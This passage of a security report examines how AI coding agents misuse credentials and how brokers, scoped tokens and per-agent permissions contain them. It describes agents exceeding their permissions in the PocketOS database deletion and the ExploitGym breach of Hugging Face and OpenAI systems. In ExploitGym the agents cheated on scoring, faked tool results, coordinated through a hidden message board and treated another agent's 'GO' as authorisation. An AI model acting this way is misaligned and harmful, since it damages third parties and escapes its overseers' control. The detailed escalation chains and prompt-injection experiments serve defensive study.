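In the UNC6426 case, the malware didn't need an AI tool to take the employee's GitHub token, so the path into AWS would have been open even if the employee had never installed one. Some accounts give AI a larger role. Google's summary describes attackers using language models to automate the collection of credentials and move from a developer's computer to full cloud administration, and Wiz describes the malware as collecting GitHub tokens through the AI tool. In Google's detailed account, the model appears only at the start, when the malware tried to use an AI tool on the employee's computer to search for files.

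Let H be the credentials on a machine without the agent, and let A be the extra credentials the agent brings, such as logins for its MCP servers. If R(X) is the set of points in the graph that an attacker can reach with credentials X, the agent adds the points that are in R(H ∪ A) but not in R(H).

An agent that runs on a laptop with only the developer's existing access adds almost nothing to what an attacker can reach from that laptop. The agent's model key is an extra credential, but malware on the laptop could already use all the others. The agent mainly increases the chance that an attacker gets to use those credentials, because a hidden instruction or an unattended installation gives the attacker another way in.

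A shared agent can give an attacker access that the stolen account doesn't have. Suppose 50 employees can send requests to an internal agent that has access to 20 systems, while each employee's own account has access to only three. If the agent uses its own permissions for every request, an attacker who takes over any one of the 50 accounts may be able to reach all 20 systems. If it uses the requester's permissions, the attacker can still reach only three. The researchers who misused AgentCore's default role exploited the first arrangement. Binance's internal tool may have worked in a similar way, but the published sequence of events doesn't show whether it did.

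A review of employees' permissions can easily miss this risk because no individual's access has changed. Teams should add each shared agent to the graph as a separate system, with an arrow from every account that can instruct it and an arrow to everything it can use. They should do the same for credentials they give to AI suppliers, as Cursor's experience with Fireworks suggests.

A coding agent could also move from one system to the next itself. An attacker has to discover that a repository leads to a deployment role, but an agent may already have access to both, and its task may give it a reason to go from one to the other.

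## Agents that use credentials beyond their task

A coding agent can misuse a credential even when no attacker has tricked it and no malware has reached its machine. It may get past an obstacle by using a credential that it found or was given for another purpose. Injection filters and package scanners don't catch this, because there is no hostile text or code to detect. The service that receives the request can't detect the problem either, because the token is valid even if nobody wanted the action.

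### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. According to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes an agent that found a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request then deleted the production volume and, as far as Crane could tell, its backups, in nine seconds.

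Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent used a long-lived token stored on the user's machine. The two accounts differ on what Railway's tokens allow. Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom web addresses, and was shocked that it could delete a database. He concluded that every Railway token is "effectively root", with full administrator rights.

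That conclusion goes too far. Abdelwahab explains that this token was the broadest type, covering everything in a user's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and users could limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. But he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

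A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it might not have suited Crane's purpose, because the web addresses presumably belonged to the live service. A project token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume, because the workspace and project limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Crane's narrower complaint, that he couldn't create a token for one kind of operation, is therefore better supported than his claim about root access.

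### Rules, confirmations and an undo period

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of why it acted. The evidence for the request and the token is much stronger, because both companies describe them.

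The rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command. A sensible reader would apply the rule to databases too, but a list of forbidden commands will always leave something out. Crane is still right that written instructions influence a model without restricting what its token can do.

For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway later restored the database. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

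Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour period to the API. Crane wanted a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

A confirmation would stop a wrong deletion before it caused an outage, but it would also hold up every script that legitimately deletes old volumes. An undo period would not interrupt those scripts, and it works even if nobody is watching when the deletion happens, provided that somebody notices within two days. Neither would help if an agent used the token to copy customer records to the wrong place, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

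Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent that can run commands can ignore the MCP server and use any other token on the disk, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS.

### One credential for many agents

A much larger case began with a credential that the agents were supposed to have. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could reach the internet.

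According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of these workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. The credential was meant for fetching packages, but it also let agents leave files that other agents could read. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board. The credential permitted this, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

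On 26 June, agents found a flaw in Artifactory that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the store and crashed it. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July.

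The next day, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store. They also set up a new message board by writing messages in the names of new folders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent could create these folders without logging in.

Removing the shared credential was necessary but not enough. If each workload had had its own login that could only read packages, the first message board would have been much harder to build, and OpenAI could have traced actions to a specific agent and cut off only that one. The second board shows that the store also had to reject changes from anyone who hadn't logged in, and a general-purpose package store isn't designed to keep its users from noticing one another.

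Agents that share credentials can also reach more than the same agents working separately. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the sets of credentials that different agents hold, and let R again stand for everything reachable from a set. Separately, the agents can reach R(H₁), R(H₂) and so on, but together they can reach R(H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ …), which includes more whenever a step needs a combination of credentials that no single agent holds. A security team that checks each sandbox by itself will miss these steps.

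### From 14 user tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens belonged to people who had no connection with the test. Agents had already used other people's exposed tokens during training in May, and by 9 July they also had a leaked login to a storage service, which they used to store files.

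An inventory of OpenAI's own credentials could not include these tokens. Once an agent can reach the internet, its starting set H includes every working credential that anyone has published by mistake, and GitGuardian's counts suggest there are many. Automatic scanning might have missed these 14 because the published copies may have lacked the prefix that scanners look for. OpenAI writes that the agent had to reconstruct the tokens, and the agent's notes mention adding a prefix.

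The table shows the path of the credentials from that point on. A worker is a program that processes the datasets users upload, and a cluster is a group of machines that the software Kubernetes manages together.

| Credential | How the agents got it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 user tokens | Found in a public dataset | The ability to upload files under other people's accounts |
| A worker's production credentials | A flaw made the worker return its own environment variables | Cloud storage and some private data |
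| A worker's service account token | Taken after a further flaw let agents run commands on workers | The secret of a tool that controls access to the clusters |
| That tool's secret | Read with the service account token | A list of about 54 destinations, and administrator-level access to one cluster |
| Keys to the private network and the code store | Found among the clusters' stored secrets | Four private code repositories |

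An agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face worker on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from that worker to administrator or machine-level access in several clusters. They ran code on 41 workers in total. They also took the temporary cloud credentials that some of these machines could request from the metadata service.

The software flaws mattered most at the start, because they got the agents onto the workers. After that, the agents advanced mainly by using one credential to read another. To steal the code repositories, they needed a key to the code and a key to Hugging Face's private network, because Hugging Face accepted connections only from that network. They had found both. They used the second key to connect a sandbox to the network; they had broken into the sandbox earlier, and it belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They then changed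 one private repository and got its build system to run a job, but nobody merged the change and it never reached production.

Two changes would probably have helped most. Hugging Face could have blocked the workers' service account from reading the access tool's secret, which the account had no evident need to read. The workers opened files from strangers, so they were the machines most likely to be attacked. Hugging Face could also have given each cluster its own credential for the tool, so that losing one didn't expose the others.

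Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, before either company knew where the intruder came from. The disclosure describes the same route, in which an AI system got in through a malicious dataset, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. It revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

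The credentials also helped connect the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its systems were broken into. Because both companies identified the same credentials through their own investigations, the main outline of this incident is better established than that of most incidents in earlier sections.

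Hugging Face's logs show that the agents worked fast. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside its systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day and lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, more than five a minute. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

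Investigators also had to avoid exposing the credentials again. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

### Where narrow permissions held

One agent got much less from its worker. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and repeated the attack on a different Hugging Face machine. It obtained a temporary credential that identified it as that machine. The credential let it read information about the machine and the worker's pod, the small group of containers in which the worker ran. Kubernetes refused when the agent requested a wider list of the cluster's contents and then the cluster's stored secrets.

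The agent could run commands and held a valid credential, but its attempt to gain further access was refused because it lacked permission. The refusal did not depend on the model's judgement or on anyone noticing the attack.

However, it protected only that one path. On another worker, an agent used a service account token with wider permissions and reached the access tool's secret. Narrowing most of a cluster's credentials may therefore add very little protection if an attacker on a worker can still read one with broad permissions.

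### Movement inside OpenAI's own cloud

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that didn't contribute to the Hugging Face breach. Most of it happened on 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face ended, and one of the runs used a different internal model.

On that day, agents exploited a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine running it. From there they gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. In a separate run, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

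The compromised machine held tokens for the system that builds and deploys OpenAI's research environment. With these and other cloud credentials, agents read 956 secrets from a central secrets store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

Keeping secrets in a central store is usually safer than scattering them in files over many machines. But a machine that can request every secret in the store is about as dangerous as one that has them all on its disk. A build system rarely needs the credentials for the intrusion detection tool, and an attacker who holds them might be able to interfere with that tool.

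The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets and created a new administrator account. A human response that would be fast for an ordinary intrusion can still be slow compared with how quickly an agent with valid credentials can act.

### Why the agents used other people's credentials

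Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board after 8 July and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

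Most of the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, and before the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring system would also check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so the break-in didn't help them.

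The agents often recognised that they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." It carried on because the attack might help it reach the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. No person had authorised this, and the agent that posted the message had no right to the credentials either.

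Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left, but over 90% of the 533 active at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on the public traces they left, found that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched its internal chat for information about their test.

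These findings about motive are less certain than the record of which systems the agents entered. Wijk and colleagues had six days to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught only later. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results faked by the agents under investigation, though the only fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The central finding is still hard to doubt, because so many of the agents under investigation plainly stated that they were out of bounds.

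Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that the main model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around its environment's limits, and that it did so more often as training went on. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely when a task is broken, and to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials.

This incident and the one at PocketOS differed enormously in scale, but in both, a task was blocked and a working credential was within reach. Teams can't prevent every blocked task, but they can make it easy for an agent to report one, for example by accepting "this test needs a password that I don't have" as finished work.

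### Anthropic's test incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

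Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The Claude models had permission to attack targets they had been told were imitations, whereas some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were attacking a real company. The Claude cases were therefore partly a mistake about where the permission applied. The PocketOS agent seems to have made a similar mistake, if its explanation is accurate, because it believed it was deleting a staging volume. Firmer instructions to stay within the task won't help much when an agent is wrong about which systems the task covers. The same mistake is harmless if the agent's token works only in staging, or if the test network has no route to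 the internet.

### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI stresses that the models in its incident ran with reduced safeguards. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also lacked the system prompts (standing instructions) and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

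After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the software and system prompt from its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

The hundredfold reduction is good evidence that the setup around a model strongly affects how it behaves. But OpenAI says only that the rate "can drop" by that much, not that it always will, and doesn't give the rate before the reduction. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. That estimate is crude, because the agents encouraged one another and a smaller group might never have formed. Even a few agents could matter, though, because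 a single agent found the 14 user tokens, and its discovery was enough to equip all the others.

The PocketOS case also shows that ordinary safeguards can fail, and that developers shouldn't expect such misuse only from research models with their protections removed. The agent was a commercial product running a leading model, with safety rules in its instructions and no message board to mislead it. It came from companies other than OpenAI, so the case is little evidence about OpenAI's products in particular.

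In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) attributes the incident to a familiar failure of isolation rather than to AI, because every sandbox could reach one shared service that had network access. He is right that the weakness was an old one and that OpenAI should have planned for the sandbox to fail. But the agents also found several previously unknown software flaws and combined them with stolen credentials across several organisations within days, with no person directing them. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years is much more dangerous when hundreds of agents are looking for a way out.

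OpenAI could have noticed sooner, because it already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, in June the staff on call had seen an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

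## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

The PocketOS agent could delete a production volume because it could read a file that held a working token. Removing every credential that the task didn't need would have prevented that, but some tasks do need one. The web shop's agent has to deliver its finished code to GitHub, which accepts changes only from authorized users. A credential broker, a service outside the agent's sandbox, lets the agent do this without holding the token by adding the credential to permitted requests.

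### How a broker handles a request

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that runs on the developer's own computer, outside the sandbox. Suppose the developer has stored a GitHub token in the computer's keychain, and the agent wants to open a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes):

1. The agent runs GitHub's command-line tool in the sandbox. The tool finds a placeholder where the token would normally be and puts it in the request.
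2. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether the token may go to that destination.
3. If the rule allows it, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
4. GitHub carries out the request, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

The reply normally doesn't contain the token, but some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. For one type of stored secret, Docker's proxy masks any copies it finds in the reply. Docker warns that this can fail, for example if a service splits the secret across several fields.

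Brokers differ most in what they check at step 2. Docker's proxy mainly checks the destination, while Anthropic's proxy for cloud sessions was designed to check the content of a request too. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, Git logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose, and before attaching the real token, the proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch.

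The research protocol *SUDP* (2026) adds a step in which the user approves each request. The broker turns the agent's request into an exact description of the operation, including a fingerprint of its contents, and the user approves only that operation. The description has to cover every field that affects what the request can do, because otherwise an agent could get approval for one action and carry out another.

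SSH keys can work in a similar way. Docker can forward login challenges from the sandbox to a program on the host that signs them, so the agent can use the private key but can't copy it. This forwarding is on by default, although sandbox add-ons in Docker's newest format have to request it. A sandboxed agent may therefore be able to log in with any key the developer has loaded, wherever the network rules allow an SSH connection.

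### Copying a secret and using it

If the credential is inside the sandbox, an intruder who controls the agent can copy it and do anything its permissions allow, from any computer that the service accepts, until the credential stops working. If a broker holds the credential outside the sandbox, the intruder can do only what both the permissions and the broker allow, and only while they control something that can reach the broker.

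A broker stops an intruder from stealing the secret. It also keeps the secret out of the model's context, the session record and any code the agent writes, which prevents most of the accidental leaks described earlier. But the intruder can still request harmful actions that the rules permit.

If the broker accepts everything the token can do, P ∩ B equals P. This is close to what happens in Docker's GitHub setup, where Docker says the agent can use GitHub's API as it would from the host. The same would have been true at PocketOS if a broker had added the Railway token to every request sent to Railway. The agent would never have seen the token, but it could still have deleted the production volume unless the broker had a rule refusing deletions.

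The GitHub comment that leaked a private file in July 2026 is the clearest real case. The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents on CI runners, which GitHub had designed to keep secrets from agents. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before the attack became public, describes the design. One proxy holds the login to the model provider, and a separate gateway holds the keys to the agent's other tools. The agent can only propose changes, which the system checks after the agent has finished.

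None of this stopped the researchers at Noma Labs, because their attack didn't need a secret. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and its settings permitted every action the attack needed. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma Labs rated the flaw critical.

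GitHub had acknowledged in March that an agent without secrets could still do harm, although its examples were milder, such as flooding a project with pointless issues. It had also planned rules based on whether a repository is public or private. Such a rule could have stopped the leak by preventing an agent from posting publicly after it had read private code.

### A test of vault-mediated execution

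Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker that they call a vault. All five researchers work at Corvic AI, and the vault is the company's own product. They begin by dividing the harm from a credential into five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What a vault changes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a key into a prompt, a source file or a tool's settings | Nobody needs to put it there |
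| Propagation | Copies reach the conversation history, logs, memory and generated code | There is nothing to copy |
| Trigger | A hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake leads to disclosure or misuse | The agent can still make the mistake |
| Execution | The key's permissions allow reading, deleting, publishing or spending | The permissions stay the same |
| Persistence | A thief reuses a long-lived key outside the original session | The agent has no key to give away |

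The paper lists persistence among the stages that a vault alone doesn't address. It argues that an agent can still carry out a destructive operation that it is permitted to perform, but this applies only to execution. The paper's risk scores also contradict the claim about persistence, because the score for reusing a long-lived token falls from 20 to 8.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. In each, code in the vault's sandbox could use one connection to an outside service, either GitHub or FRED, a source of economic data. They wrote down beforehand the result they expected from every check.

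The code made a successful authenticated request to GitHub without having the token. It then looked for credentials in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own outgoing request, and found none. The researchers also sent requests to three wrong destinations, echo services that send back whatever they receive, and the vault didn't add the token. Requests to the metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud got no answer. All 16 security checks had the expected result.

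The FRED connection failed because FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to put it in a header. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues reasonably count this as a configuration failure rather than a security failure, but it also weakens that experiment's other results. An echo service would receive no key from a vault that never adds one correctly, so the key's absence doesn't show that the vault withheld it. The researchers had planned a successful request in each experiment to rule out this problem. The GitHub experiment is therefore much better evidence.

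Sixteen checks on one product can show that the design is possible, but not how often it fails. The researchers didn't test what happens when a permitted site redirects a request elsewhere, or when an attacker controls the permitted site. They also didn't test the vault's own storage, its administrators' access or the separation between customers.

The experiments did not include a prompt injection either. The researchers scored the remaining risk by judgement, on a scale that goes up to 25. The score for prompt injection falls from 25 to 12, but the score for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. The researchers say the most valuable next step is to run a standard set of injection attacks against an agent that uses the vault, which would replace the judged score for prompt injection with a measurement.

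### CapScope and permissions fixed in advance

A broker limits the requests that leave the sandbox. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies a similar idea to everything a coding agent does with its tools, including reading and changing files and running commands. Its system, CapScope, fixes the agent's permissions before the agent reads any text an attacker could have written.

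At the start of a task, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on what the agent may use. The limit is stored outside the model's context, so a hidden instruction that the agent reads later can't raise it.

CapScope then divides the permissions among four agents: one coordinates the work, one runs the tests, one edits the code and one checks the result. Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of action (read, write or run) and φ is a condition on its details, such as "the file is in the source folder". CapScope allows a tool call only if the agent making it holds a permission for that type of action and the call meets the permission's condition. Agents can pass on only permissions within the task's limit.

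Suppose the web shop's test output contains a hidden instruction to replace a key in the source code. CapScope blocks the change because the agent that reads the output can run tests but can't write to the source folder. A separate agent edits the code, and it doesn't see the test output.

The researchers built five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. They put malicious instructions in five locations: the README file, the agent's instruction file (`AGENTS.md`), a skill, a comment in the source code, and the output of the tests. The instructions were to run a program in the project or write to one of the project's files, neither of which was needed to fix the bug. The researchers ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in total.

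| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all the agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

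The general list blocked familiar dangerous actions, such as reading `.env` files or running commands as administrator, but it made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project files. The shared policy helped more, but it had to allow everything any agent needed, so the agent that read the hostile text could also edit the code.

Under CapScope, the model followed the hostile text and attempted the attack in 34 of the 75 runs. The permission check blocked every attempt in 31 of those 34 runs. Most of the protection therefore came from the check, and that protection should depend less on the choice of model than a defence that relies on the model refusing.

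All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. An attacker can choose where to put the text, so the success rate for that file, 3 of 15, is a better guide to the remaining risk than the overall rate of 3 of 75. Under the shared policy, 11 of 15 attacks through the same file succeeded. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for the attacks that still work. Sometimes an agent receives a broader permission than it needs, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. In other cases, the hostile text influences how the coordinating agent divides the work, so that it passes on the permission the attacker wants.

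CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two runs, the first model call had left out permission to edit the file with the bug. In two others, the agent that ran the tests found the right fix but wasn't allowed to make it, and the system didn't pass the work to the agent that was. In the last three, the tests passed but the run exceeded its 15-minute time limit. The longer average time comes partly from such slow runs; the median was 208 seconds. In 27 runs, the model repeated an attack that CapScope had refused.

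These results come from one model, qwen3.5-flash, and from repairs much smaller than most real work. The necessary permissions would be harder to predict from file names alone for a large change to unfamiliar code.

None of the attacks in the experiment tried to steal a secret, and CapScope isn't designed to prevent such theft. Its rule for running commands lets agents use search tools on files outside the permitted folders. A permitted test can also run any code in the project with all the rights of the account running the test. The experiment is strong evidence for dividing permissions among agents, but a team would still need a sandbox and a broker to protect its credentials.

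### Three ways to deliver the web shop's code

In the earlier example of the web shop's container, a hijacked agent used its deployment token to put harmful code on the live site. The team could give the agent one of three kinds of access instead.

The first is the developer's GitHub token, an older "classic" token with access to repositories. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, such a token can reach every repository its owner can, including personal ones. The second is a fine-grained token the developer has limited to the shop's repository, with permission to change code and open pull requests. The third is a broker that only opens pull requests, while the agent itself can only read the shop's repository.

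The table assumes that the intruder controls the agent and has found some way to send data out.

| What the intruder tries to do | Full token | Token for one repository | Broker for pull requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the token and use it later from another computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the shop's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the company's other private code | Yes, whatever the developer can read | No | No |
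| Change the main branch, and so the live shop | Yes, unless branch rules prevent it | Yes, unless branch rules prevent it | Only if someone merges the pull request |
| Change the files that define CI jobs | Yes, if the token includes that permission | Yes, if the token includes that permission | No, by default |
| Propose harmful code for review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Limiting the token to one repository protects the company's other code but does little to protect the live shop. The broker also protects the shop if the pull request's reviewer notices the harmful code.

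GitHub Agentic Workflows offers this third arrangement. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the agent's changes go into a file, and a separate job with its own permissions applies them to a new branch and opens the pull request. By default, the job opens one pull request per run, marks it as a draft and rejects very large changes. It also rejects changes to CI settings, package lists and agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, the file behind CapScope's three failures.

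Pull requests opened this way don't start CI jobs by default. Otherwise, a CI job would run the agent's code before anyone had read it, perhaps on a machine with valuable credentials. The drawback is that reviewers don't see test results until someone starts the tests. A team can turn on automatic tests, but should first check which secrets those jobs receive.

A team can also undo most of this protection in the settings. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, some configurations let the separate job publish content or merge pull requests automatically. The agent still wouldn't hold a token, but if hijacked, it could once again change the live shop.

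### A separate identity for the agent

Branch rules restrict an agent only if they apply to the identity it uses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* described a proxy that accepted pushes only to the session's current branch. By late November, Anthropic was leaving that decision to GitHub, which applies the repository's rules to whatever access the user has connected. The agent can therefore bypass any rule that the user can. Senior developers often have bypass rights, so a team that relied on the July behaviour should check its branch rules.

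An agent with its own identity doesn't inherit such exceptions. It also can't approve a colleague's pull request in the developer's name, and the team can cut off its access without locking the developer out. On GitHub, an organisation can create this identity with a GitHub App, which GitHub recommends over personal tokens for long-lived connections. The web shop's team could give the app permission to read the shop's repository and open pull requests, and leave merging to people.

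Separate identities can also divide access to one service. Kenney and colleagues recommend different identities for reading and writing, so that an agent that only investigates a problem can't change anything. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI similarly tells developers who connect their own sandboxes to its agents that they should keep the main API key outside the sandbox and put a restricted key inside. Agent-written code can read the restricted key, but that key works only for connecting a sandbox.

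*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, found only two papers on how a service should identify an agent and the person it acts for. One extends existing login standards with credentials for agents. The other shows formally that when agents pass work along a chain, one unverifiable agent makes every agent after it unverifiable.

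### What coding agents and hosts offer

By late 2026, several widely used products kept at least some credentials away from the agent, though they protected different ones.

| Product | What stays out of the agent's reach | What the agent can still read or use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions | The user's GitHub credential | A short-lived session credential, and any environment variable |
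| Codex cloud | Secrets that the team makes available only during setup | Environment variables, for the whole task |
| Docker Sandboxes | Stored API keys, GitHub tokens and SSH keys | Everything those credentials permit at the approved destinations |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Model keys, tool keys and tokens that can make changes | Whatever the workflow lets it read |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Nothing, if the user puts a GitHub token in the sandbox | The token itself, although network rules limit its use |

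Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes a protection for cloud sessions that covers only GitHub credentials. In July, Anthropic had no secrets store for other credentials and advised users not to put any in environment variables, because every command can read those variables. A company that runs the sessions on its own machines is responsible for protecting the GitHub credentials itself.

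OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that setup scripts in Codex cloud can use secrets, for instance to download private packages, before Codex removes them. A compromised package could still steal a secret during setup, when the internet is available. Codex also can't remove a copy that a setup script has saved to a file. Teams should check what their setup scripts leave behind, especially because Codex may reuse the prepared container for up to 12 hours.

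NVIDIA's OpenShell takes the opposite approach to Docker's proxy. It leaves the token in the sandbox but restricts what the agent can do with it. NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* has the user paste the token into the conversation, which also sends it to the model's provider. The first attempt to push code then fails because the default rules let the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. Those rules would limit a hijacked agent inside the sandbox, but not a thief who got the token from a log.

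Companies that sell secrets managers have added brokers for agents that run on a developer's own computer. Infisical's broker can start Claude Code or Codex in a sandbox with placeholders instead of secrets. 1Password says its connection to Codex lets the agent manage the names of a project's settings but doesn't return their values. The program Codex is working on still receives the values when it runs, so a team should check whether the agent could change that program to print them.

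### Work that the restrictions block

Narrow permissions sometimes prevent legitimate work. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can't yet do some things that classic tokens can, such as download from GitHub's package service, work across several organisations at once or contribute to a public project the user doesn't belong to. A team that needs to do any of these may have to keep a classic token.

A broker makes it safer to let an agent install private packages. Docker suggests a custom secret that the proxy inserts only in requests to GitHub's package service. If the developer uses a classic token that can only read packages, the agent can use it only to install them.

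Programs that need a key while they run won't work if secrets are available only during setup. In a forum thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer describes one such program, written in Python, that calls several language models and needs a key for each. Putting the keys in environment variables would let the program run, but the agent could read them. A broker or a separate test key with a low spending limit would be safer.

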